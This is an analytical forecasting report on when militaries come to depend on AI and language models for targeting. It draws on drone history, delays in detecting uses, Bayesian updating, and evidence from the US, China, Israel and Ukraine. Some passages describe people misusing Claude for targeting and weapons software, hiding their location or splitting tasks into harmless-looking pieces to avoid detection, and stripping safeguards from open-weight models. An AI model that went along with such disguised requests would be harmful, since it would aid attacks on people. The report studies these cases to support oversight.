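At this growth rate, the number of patrols at first doubles about every 15 months, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes eight years. The curve fits the June 2007 count poorly, probably because the surge in Iraq suddenly raised demand. It fits the other counts well, but only because the ceiling was already known from the later ones.

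A forecaster in May 2008 would not have had those counts. Three curves with very different ceilings all pass exactly through the figures for mid-2004 and May 2008:

| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate per year | Curve's figure for June 2007 | Forecast for May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 18 | 48 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 17 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 17 | 234 |

All three miss the June 2007 count of 10 by about the same amount, so that count would not have helped to choose among them. While the number in use is far below the ceiling, growth is almost exponential and the ceiling hardly affects the number.

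Official plans were also a poor guide. An officer quoted in *The Reaper Harvest* recalled that planners in 2003 were aiming for 24 patrols by 2010, but the Air Force had 39 before that year began. The growth stopped near 65 because Defense Secretary Robert Gates had set that number as the goal. A few years of doubling in Maven's user count likewise do not show where its growth will stop.

The curve also doesn't directly measure dependence. Troops apparently depended on the drones by the end of 2009, when the number of patrols was about 60 percent of its eventual peak. This is only one case, so that percentage can't be treated as a rule for language models.

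### Cost and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, proposed a general explanation for such delays in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Under Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory*, how a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. Commercial demand lowers the cost, because civilian customers pay for much of the development. Change is harder for an old organisation that has a narrow idea of its job and rarely experiments. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise around them, so few countries have mastered them.

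A language model added to Maven costs little by military standards and runs on existing networks. The theory therefore predicts that uses that don't change people's jobs, such as putting a summary at the top of each target file, will spread quickly. Uses that require a command to merge or retrain its intelligence and operations staffs should spread slowly. Maven's history supports the second prediction. Probasco calls building the Maven Smart System "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one".

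Dependence for judgement needs no reorganisation, though, so the theory implies that it could come before dependence for pace. The estimates for Central Command suggest the opposite order, but they rest on so little evidence that the theory is a fair reason to doubt that order.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that competition between militaries depends on how broadly each one integrates a capability. They warn that without better training and policy, AI adoption will stay limited to a few early-adopter offices. They may be right about the Pentagon as a whole, but one of those offices could be the targeting staff of a combatant command, and adoption there would be enough for the level 3 question.

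### Whether language models will follow the older pattern

The strongest reason to expect a shorter wait is that language models arrive by software update. Expanding the Predator fleet took more aircraft, crews and ground stations. A better model can reach every Maven user without any of these, and developers release new ones within months. The January strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Aegis had part of this advantage in the 1980s, when engineers fixed early faults with software patches instead of the rewiring that older systems needed.

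But a quick update is only one part of adoption. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". Analysts also need permission to give the model their data, a problem that GAO found largely unsolved. Training takes even longer. The U.S. Army announced only in March 2026 that it would build Maven into its training and education, six years after its soldiers started testing it for targeting. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon also missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, although it had announced the launch of Agent Network in June.

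These delays probably affect how quickly dependence spreads from one command to the next more than when it first occurs. Central Command had already connected its data and trained its users when Claude arrived, so some of the usual delay was already over.

War can shorten the time between testing a system and using it in operations. The Air Force sent armed Predators overseas the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and took five days that month to set up the system for flying them from the United States. Central Command put Maven into operations within weeks of the October 2023 attack on Israel. In both cases, the military had already run trials and had a working system. Peace can slow adoption, as it did when officials removed the Predator's lasers after the Kosovo war.

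An accident could also stop adoption, but the cases here provide little evidence that it would. The Army kept Patriot after two friendly-fire incidents led to an inquiry into its crews and training. The strike on the school in Minab did not stop the use of Maven either. An accident that investigators clearly traced to a language model might have a larger effect, especially if it killed American troops.

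### From first combat use to dependence

The seven estimated waits in the reference table are 0, 2, 3, 7, 8, 12 and 14 years, with a median of 7. Patriot's wait of zero is a poor guide to language models because people could not do Patriot's job by hand, while staffs could still build target lists without a language model. The two longest waits are also doubtful guides, because the 12 years for Patriot are an upper limit and the Predator's 14 include the years before satellite links let crews fly it from the United States. The remaining four waits range from two to eight years.

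The first reported combat use of a commercial language model was in the raid on Venezuela in January 2026. If adoption takes as long from that date as it did for earlier military software, the military would come to depend on these models between 2028 and 2034. The early part of that range is more likely because the closest precedent, the Maven Smart System, took about three years even though it had to connect the data that language models now use.

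Only one of the seven waits was shorter than a year, which would suggest a chance of about 14 percent that Central Command already depended on language models to keep up its pace in late 2026. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 40 percent. The two figures would be closer if staff had used Claude in earlier operations that nobody reported. A dated forecast has to give some weight to both figures, but the seven waits come from only four systems, so they deserve less weight than seven independent cases would.

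The range is also subject to selection bias, because systems that became indispensable are much easier to find than those militaries abandoned. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* describes an Air Force drone that fired an air-to-ground missile in December 1971. The Air Force never put it into service and lost interest in drones after Vietnam. Thirty years passed before a Predator fired a missile in combat. GAO also notes that the Pentagon's attempts to connect its systems have "often been unsuccessful".

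The seven waits therefore cover only systems that became indispensable, and five of them, or 71 percent, were eight years or less. If half of all comparable systems never became indispensable, the chance of dependence within eight years would fall to about 36 percent. That figure is probably too low for language models, because they have already reached combat and the armed drone of 1971 never did. If a quarter of the systems that reach combat never become indispensable, the chance would be about 54 percent. A less biased reference class would start with every command-and-control program in an old budget, such as the one for 2005, and trace what happened to each, including those the Pentagon cancelled.

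## How much public reporting detects, and how late

The forecast so far measures the time to dependence from the January 2026 raid on Venezuela. If staff used Claude in an earlier campaign and nobody reported that use, the period began sooner.

Forecasters should assume that public reporting misses some military uses of AI models, describes a few that never happened, and comes late. The *detection lag* is the time between a military use of a model and the first credible public report of it.

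### A strike that nobody can trace

On the night of 2 February 2024, an American strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The strike was part of a wave of strikes in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's Schuyler Moore said Maven had helped narrow down the targets for that wave. The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) carried Moore's interview with Bloomberg on 26 February, 24 days after the strikes. According to Bloomberg News, Moore said Maven helped find possible targets but didn't verify them.

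The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked whether AI was to blame. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a Central Command spokesperson answered that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

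The second answer is more believable. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target, so those assessments could not have shown whether software played a role.

Some records of AI use may exist outside public reporting. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. An auditor could use such labels to trace a model's output into a target file, if staff keep the label when they copy the text. Forecasters may never detect a use that nobody recorded.

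### Ten cases

| What happened | When | First credible report | Detection lag | Who made it public | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Somalia, and civilian deaths there | From December 2017 | Before-and-after count in November 2026 | Almost 9 years | Investigators | Which strikes used it |
| Maven in the raid on the Islamic State leader | October 2019 | 2026 | Over 6 years | A journalist's book | What a second Pentagon review found |
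| Kargu-2 drones in Libya (disputed) | Spring 2020 | March 2021 | 9 to 12 months | UN investigators | Whether any attack was autonomous |
| Maven in the strikes on Iraq and Syria | 2 February 2024 | 26 February 2024 | 24 days | A named official | Its part in each strike |
| Claude's arrival on classified networks | Late 2024 | November 2024 | Little or none | The companies | Its uses in 2025 |
| Terms of the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies | July 2025 | September 2026 | Almost 14 months | A lawsuit | The redacted passages |
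| Claude in the raid on Venezuela | January 2026 | Mid-February 2026 | About 6 weeks | Unnamed sources | What staff did with it |
| Claude in the Iran war | From 28 February 2026 | By 4 March 2026 | 4 days at most | Unnamed sources | Its part in each strike |
| New joint targeting doctrine | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 8 to 12 weeks | Internal documents | Most of the text |
| ChatGPT and Grok replace Claude in Maven | Probably April to July 2026 | September 2026 | About 6 to 20 weeks | A named official | Which steps they work on |

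Public reporting can reveal that a military uses AI years before it reveals AI's part in a particular attack. An article in December 2017 already described Maven's algorithms supporting missions against ISIS. But Maven's part in the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) retells how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm and told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. NPR's investigation led the Pentagon to open a second review, but still nobody outside the military learned that software had found the vehicle.

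### What brings a use to light

Claude's role in Venezuela and Iran became public quickly because of the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. On the fifth day of the Iran war, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal story that listed "target identification" among Claude's tasks. Some other unnamed sources described a smaller role.

ChatGPT and Grok then took over the same work without a similar dispute. The public knows of the change mainly because Emil Michael wanted to show that it had gone well. There seems to be no comparable account of what either model has done in a strike. A forecaster who counted news stories would conclude that language models became less important to targeting after ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude, though the newer models may well do more.

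Officials who are proud of a system also reveal information about it, as Moore did, but they tend to describe whole campaigns or capacities and leave out failures. Vendors' disclosures are also incomplete. Palantir's November 2024 announcement about Claude described what the military could use but not how it would use it. A few AI companies also publish reports on foreign misuse of their models.

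Lawsuits are slower but produce better evidence. After a lawsuit that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped bring, Biddle published the terms of the four AI companies' contracts, almost 14 months after the Pentagon announced the contracts. People filing freedom-of-information requests have to name the documents they want, so requests are a poor way to find uses of AI that nobody suspects.

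How military doctrine becomes public matters as much as how long it takes. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, reported on a 230-page Pentagon manual about choosing targets. He did so 193 days after the manual's date and could point readers to the manual itself. The 2026 doctrine became public in less than half that time, but according to Amoussou it did so through internal documents that Bloomberg's reporters had seen, and readers got only a few phrases from it.

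Investigators of civilian harm depend on what the military discloses afterwards, and it has been disclosing less. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. Congress still requires an annual review. In *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, Airwars (2026) found the Pentagon's admission about two 2025 attacks in Yemen in one such report, which was leaked to the media before it was available online.

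Somalia is an example of how these influences can combine. American bombing there set a record in 2026 but got almost no coverage in the United States. Somalia was also one of the first places where the military tried Maven. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. If commands try new software where few people are watching, reporters are least likely to find the first uses of a language model for a new task.

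### The study of early Maven use in Somalia

The investigation behind the Somalia entry uses Airwars' records to compare alleged American strikes in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the investigation, takes that date from Manson, who gives it as the date Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

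| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The last row corresponds to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. If the true share had not changed, a gap that wide would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons, so we can't conclude from these numbers that strikes became more dangerous to civilians.

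Even a clear increase would have several possible causes. Bot Mutiny lists those given in the investigation itself. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without new software. A stronger design would add a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven didn't arrive.

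The largest gap is that nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. According to Shabibi, the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used it is still classified. The early models' reported accuracy does little to fill this gap. Manson reports that they correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10 percent, but Maven's engineers had trained the first models on drone video from Somalia, so the models presumably did better there.

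The investigation's main conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to officials who claim it did, but it doesn't show that Maven had no such effect. The records don't identify which strikes used AI, so they could hardly have revealed one. Maven was then a computer-vision project, so the study has no direct bearing on language models. It is useful for this forecast as a measure of delay, because outsiders with careful records still can't say what the software did almost nine years after it arrived.

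### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known reported autonomous attack on people may not have been autonomous. In spring 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove back the army of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by either ordinary armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel added that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

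The panel's job was to document breaches of an arms embargo. Its table of violations records that it identified the Kargu-2 in Libya on 27 May 2020, which is good evidence that the drone was there. The claim about autonomy takes up a sentence or two of a 548-page document and describes how the drones were programmed, not what they did in any one attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel didn't say for certain that such a system had killed anyone.

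The report is dated 8 March 2021, but the press took more than two months to notice the passage. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* credits the writers Zak Kallenborn and David Hambling with spotting it. By 29 May, Axios had published *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), which opened by stating without qualification that an autonomous drone had attacked soldiers, and put "if confirmed" in the next paragraph. Many outlets ran similar stories, all based on the same few lines, so the draft forecast questions require two news organisations with their own sources.

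Turkey denied the UN report. EurAsian Times reports that the head of STM, the state-owned company that makes the drone, said an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the attack. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, a Turkish official named Demir says the armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order. Both denials are weak evidence, because the two men would probably have said the same if the report had been true. STM's marketing had advertised machine learning that could act against vehicles and people.

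In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the Red Cross, Rešlová quotes experts who disagree about how to interpret the panel's report. Kallenborn thinks it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepts that the drone can operate autonomously but says "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also notes that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, so investigators would struggle to link any death to one weapon.

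Kallenborn also explains why the dispute may never end: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Investigators can identify the drone from its wreckage, but they can't tell whether a person or the software chose its target. Similarly, if a warehouse is bombed after an officer reads a language model's summary, the damage doesn't show whether the officer also opened the forty reports it summarized. To find out, a forecaster needs logs or testimony from someone who was there.

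### What a year of silence is worth

Suppose that a forecaster thinks there is a 0.6 chance that staff used a language model in a certain campaign. If they did, there is a 0.5 chance that a credible report appears within a year. If they didn't, there is still a 0.05 chance of a false report. A year passes and nothing appears. Bayes' rule compares the two ways in which that could have happened:

> Used, but not reported: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
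>
> Not used, and not reported: 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38
>
> Chance of use after a year of silence: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 0.44

The absence of a public report lowers the probability that the event happened from 60 to 44 percent, which is far from proof that nothing happened. A report would have raised the probability to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94 percent.

The middle number is the hardest to estimate. In the table, reporters revealed three American combat uses within a year (the 2024 strikes, Venezuela and Iran) and missed the Baghdadi raid for six years. Three in four is likely to overstate the detection rate, because the table can only include uses that somebody eventually reported. An average of 0.5 is reasonable and may still be too high. The number should also vary with the circumstances. The next table keeps the 0.6 prior and the 0.05 rate of false reports.

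| Kind of use | Chance of a report within a year, if real | Probability after a year of silence | Probability after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of a public dispute | 0.9 | 14% | 96% |
| Average | 0.5 | 44% | 94% |
| Quiet, with few observers | 0.1 | 59% | 75% |

A second year without a report would lower the probability in the average case from 44 to 29 percent if the chance of a report stayed at 0.5. That chance would probably fall, because uses that somebody wants to argue about come out early, and those still secret after a year are mostly less contentious. If the chance in the second year were only 0.1, the probability would fall from 44 to 43 percent.

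Claude was already on classified networks during the 2025 bombing campaign in Yemen, and no known report connects it to the strikes. With the average figures, more than a year without such a report still leaves a probability of around 40 percent that staff used it in the strikes. A forecaster who thought commands were still setting up the software in early 2025 would start with a probability below 60 percent. If staff did use it, the two-to-eight-year wait for dependence started in 2025, and the likely range moves from 2028–2034 to 2027–2033.

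Even a striking report can leave real doubt. Before the UN panel wrote about Libya, a cautious forecaster might have put the chance of an autonomous attack there at 10 percent. Suppose the panel had a 50 percent chance of writing such a passage if an attack had occurred and a 5 percent chance if none had. The report then raises the probability of an attack to 53 percent. If the panel used the term "autonomous" loosely, and so had a 10 percent chance of writing the passage without an attack, the probability rises only to 36 percent.

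### Why recent uses look rare

Reporting delays also distort trends. A data set is *right-truncated* when it includes only events that have already been reported. Epidemiologists face this problem when they count last week's infections before all the test results are in. In the invented example below, 30 percent of uses become public by the end of the year in which they happen, 50 percent by the end of the next year, 60 percent by the end of the year after that, and 65 percent a year later. The forecaster counts the publicly known uses at the end of 2026.

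| Year of use | Share public by end of 2026 | Count seen if there were really 20 a year | Count seen if use really doubled, from 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65% | 13 | 13 of 20 |
| 2024 | 60% | 12 | 15 of 25 |
| 2025 | 50% | 10 | 16 of 32 |
| 2026 | 30% | 6 | 12 of 40 |

Reporting delays make steady use look as though it has fallen by half, and use that doubled look flat with a dip at the end. Dividing each count by the share of uses that should have become public by now corrects for this, so 6 reports for 2026 imply 6 / 0.3, or 20 uses. With so few reports the estimate is very rough, because one more would add more than three uses.

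The shares are a harder problem because right-truncation also affects the lags. Claude reached classified networks about two years ago, so nobody can yet have observed a detection lag of more than about two years for a language model there. A six-year lag like the one for the Baghdadi raid couldn't appear in the data before 2030. The lags for Venezuela and Iran are therefore short partly because the count is being made so early. Maven's older record is a better guide to how long the slow cases take, though the press now follows military AI much more closely than it did in 2019.

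### What each kind of source can establish

Most reports establish less than their headlines suggest. A source can support the claim that a model was present, that it did a certain task, or that decisions depended on it.

| Source | Presence | Task | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | Strong for availability, weak for use | Weak | None |
| Contract or doctrine, leaked or released | Strong for what the military bought or allowed | Fair, unless redacted | Weak |
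| Named official describing a success | Strong | Fair for a whole campaign, weak for one strike | Weak |
| Unnamed sources during a dispute | Fair, and strong if several outlets have their own | Weak | Weak |
| Outside investigators of a strike | Weak | Weak | None |
| Former user describing their own work | Strong | Strong | Fair |
| Audit, court record or sworn testimony that draws on logs | Strong | Strong | Strong, if it covers what reviewers opened or how staff managed without the model |

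Outside investigators are often the best source on who died, and they rank low here only because they can't see the software. Commentators sometimes infer the software's role instead. RUSI, for example, considers AI tools "almost certainly involved" in the strike on the school in Minab, but offers no evidence about that target. The inference is plausible because Central Command used such tools widely, but a forecaster who already knows about that use learns nothing new from it.

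Nearly all the public evidence on language models is in the rows that provide only weak evidence of dependence, and the last row is empty. The chance of detection should therefore differ by claim. For American forces, a 50 percent chance of detection within a year seems reasonable for presence, perhaps 20 percent for a specific task, and about 5 percent for dependence. These are judgements, and the last is little more than a guess because nobody has yet documented a case of dependence.

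Public reporting is so unlikely to reveal dependence that a lack of reports is only weak evidence against it. The current estimate is a 40 percent chance that Central Command depends on language models to keep up its pace. If dependence has a 5 percent chance of being reported in a given year, and a false report has a 1 percent chance of appearing when there is no dependence, a year without any report lowers the estimate only to 39 percent.

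The same rate limits the forecast for any question that needs public proof. Even if Central Command already depended on these models, a 5 percent chance each year of proof becoming public would add up to only 23 percent by the end of 2031, the deadline for public evidence on the draft level 3 question. A long wartime outage, or a congressional inquiry with access to Maven's logs, could raise that chance several times over.

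## Forecasting for countries other than the United States

A forecaster has to use different evidence for each country, such as purchase notices in China, a software company's records in Israel and drone wreckage in Ukraine. Most of the evidence on Central Command came from budget documents, lawsuits, leaks and officials who talked to reporters. American committees cannot demand the logs of Chinese or Russian command systems. China publishes little about its defence budget beyond the total, Russia keeps much of its military spending secret, and Israel has a critical press but also a military censor.

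If public proof that American forces depend on commercial AI models in decisions to kill has about a 5 percent chance of appearing each year, the chance for Chinese forces is probably nearer 1 percent. A year without such proof from China should therefore barely change a forecast.

### Chinese tenders, papers and patents

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertises many of its purchases publicly. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick these out of a larger set, then read many of them. Most of the targeting requests were for help finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for help assessing damage. Other requests were for software to advise commanders.

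This is good evidence of what the PLA wants, but it provides little information about language models in particular. The 9,000 requests also cover robots, virtual reality and data storage, and Probasco and colleagues didn't count them by technique because many were too vague. The collection leaves out classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive targeting software. The notices are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check the study's interpretation.

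Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, looked only for language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. They found "dozens" of notices in six months of 2025 that called for tools based on these models. The PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so if "dozens" means 50, roughly one notice in 90,000 called for such a tool. Reuters found a dozen tenders for DeepSeek and one for Alibaba's Qwen, but couldn't verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen. These counts may greatly understate use, because DeepSeek's models are free to download and a unit that already owns a suitable server needs no tender.

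Some of the notices describe work close to targeting. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one unit that wanted DeepSeek to translate, extract key information and analyse flight paths, and another that wanted a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency report on a congressional investigation, mentions a January 2026 request for command-system servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. The investigators did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek.

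Adding up the counts from different studies would be a mistake, because they may include the same projects. IANS describes a notice of 10 July for a cyber training facility that required "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice of March 2025, so the two notices may concern one project.

A tender is also several steps away from dependence. Someone has to win the contract and deliver software that works, staff have to use it routinely, and then they have to stop checking it or become unable to keep up without it. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related contract awards for 2023 and 2024, or about one for every three requests, though the two sets may not match notice for notice. Suppose that half of the contracts produce working software, a fifth of that software enters routine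 use, and staff come to depend on a tenth of what they use:

> 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/300

Fifty tenders would then give about a 15 percent chance of at least one case of dependence. Only the first fraction comes from data, and the others could easily be wrong by a factor of three. But low success rates are plausible, because most of the requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret the requests as experiments and say they can't tell which ones led to adoption.

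Articles in Chinese military journals are sometimes more informative than the tenders. Authors at the National University of Defense Technology praise DeepSeek for running on modest hardware. Other authors, cited by Cheung and Lau, complain that its smaller V3 model sometimes produces "over-aggressive target assignments" and that evaluations used too few samples. The complaints are probably better evidence of testing than the praise, since an author could copy the praise from a company's brochure but would have to try the model on a targeting problem to find this fault. The trial was presumably a simulation.

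The uses reported as under way were more modest. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes DeepSeek supporting military doctors and producing data storage plans, and mentions a manual on using it to help plan emergency evacuations. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) found a December 2024 patent application that proposed training a military language model on intercepts, satellite data and reports from human sources, though the application doesn't show that anyone built the model.

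China's military has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has hardly any strike decisions for a model to affect. The draft question about level 3 would have to cover exercises instead, and outsiders are even less likely to learn how a staff reached its decisions in those. The evidence supports placing routine Chinese use at level 1 and trials at level 2.

### The vendor's veto and the vendor's view

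DeepSeek and Qwen are *open-weight* models, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run the models on their own machines. If a planner uses Claude or ChatGPT through the developer's servers, the company can cut the planner off and may be able to read the requests. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once somebody has downloaded it.

Engineers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities into a model that its developer never sees, through *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers use the technique widely. Researchers in one PLA intelligence and cyber unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified work. They used OpenAI's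 GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI might have noticed the requests for summaries, but it could not see what the new model did.

The model's origin is hard to trace too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. In March, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) put the number of Qwen derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at more than 100,000. If a Chinese officer's target summaries came from one of them, even a leaked screenshot might not reveal which. The committee has a reason to stress the danger because it wants Americans to buy American models, but its technical point applies to every country's open-weight models. The Pentagon could also run one without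 its developer knowing.

According to the committee, a user can also strip the developer's safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Forecasters still have indirect evidence, such as technical papers, the testimony of former users, and purchases of servers and chips. McFaul and Bresnick cite a PLA laboratory's request in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen. Such a request shows which models the laboratory plans to use, but the same chips could run any other model.

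### An Iran-linked user of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. Anthropic says that in one case a user linked to Iran used Claude to help collect and analyse public information about US naval forces in the region and turn it into targeting recommendations. Anthropic banned the account and shared information with government authorities.

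Anthropic could see what the user asked and what Claude produced, but not what anyone did with the result. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any Iranian operation used the material. Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, notes that Anthropic did not name the user or the ships, bases or areas involved. Outsiders could confirm that such information is publicly available, but they could not check the link to Iran or the quality of the recommendations.

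Anthropic has an interest in looking vigilant, but it seems unlikely to have invented its account outright, because it's embarrassing for the company that its product helped someone plan attacks on the US Navy. Two months earlier, Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) had concluded that nobody had independently confirmed Iran's use of AI on the battlefield. Anthropic's account is evidence that someone linked to Iran was preparing targeting material, but it doesn't confirm that Iran used AI on the battlefield.

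Anthropic's refusal to serve a country is weak evidence that the country's forces don't use Claude. Anthropic describes six cases of weapons-related misuse, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the Yemen case, a cell used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket whose test apparently failed. Several of the users hid their location or divided the work into harmless-looking pieces. These are only the cases that Anthropic caught and chose to describe, so six is a minimum.

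Banning an account may not end a project either. One China-based user, whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions, used Claude to build software that ranked an opponent's air defences as targets. At one point, the software's default scenario was set in Taiwan. The user had also connected the software to a separate model running on an internal network. A ban would have cut off access to Claude but presumably left the ranking software working. If a command adopted that software without examining the rules Claude had helped write, strikes based on its ranking would count as level 3. In another case, a surveillance system designed with Claude's help ran entirely on local models, and Anthropic says its ban had no effect on the installed system.

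### Israel

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, from internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level in the week before Hamas's attack in October 2023. Intelligence staff used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which they could check against the army's own targeting systems. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

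A 200-fold rise shows much wider use, but the multiple is so large because use started low, and it doesn't show how much of the use concerned targets. Translation can still matter to decisions about targets. If an officer who doesn't know Arabic reads a machine translation and nobody listens to the recording, the officer relies entirely on the model for what the suspect said. That would meet the judgement condition for level 3 if officers normally approved strikes based on such translations alone.

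Microsoft announced in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence "to date" that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. Microsoft's statement could therefore be honest even if the military did the decisive work outside the company's cloud.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli unit's storage and AI services after the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 of Israel's intelligence corps kept vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. As a removal test, this mostly measured dependence on Microsoft as a vendor, because the unit had reportedly already moved its data and other companies also sell cloud services to the Israeli government. No figures are public on strike decisions before and after the services were disabled.

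In March 2025 the same news organisations reported that Unit 8200 had also built its own language model, trained on intercepted Arabic conversations, and that it was unclear whether the model was in use. A military-built model wouldn't count in a question about commercial models unless it was developed from one. Unit 8200's model gives Israel a possible fallback that no company can switch off or observe.

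*The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (Lorber, 2026), a March article from an Israeli security institute, urged Israel to move from separate AI tools to systematic use throughout the chain of command. This suggests uneven adoption, although someone arguing for wider use has a reason to understate current use. One intelligence unit could still depend heavily on AI. The best single estimate for Israel is level 2, with perhaps a one-in-three chance that some targeting staff had reached level 3 for pace by late 2026. The disputed 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets add little evidence, since Lavender was not a language model.

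### Ukraine and Russia

Drones in this war mostly need small vision models. When jamming cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, the drone has to keep a vehicle in view and steer towards it, using a cheap computer that can react within a fraction of a second. A large language model is too large and slow to run on such a computer.

The hardware is unusually well documented because crashed drones can be recovered and examined. Recorded Future describes a Russian version of the Shahed drone that Ukraine's military intelligence examined in June 2025. It carried an Nvidia computer and a thermal camera, which would let it identify targets and guide itself without satellite navigation. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, investigators can't tell from the wreckage whether the drone ever chose a target without an operator.

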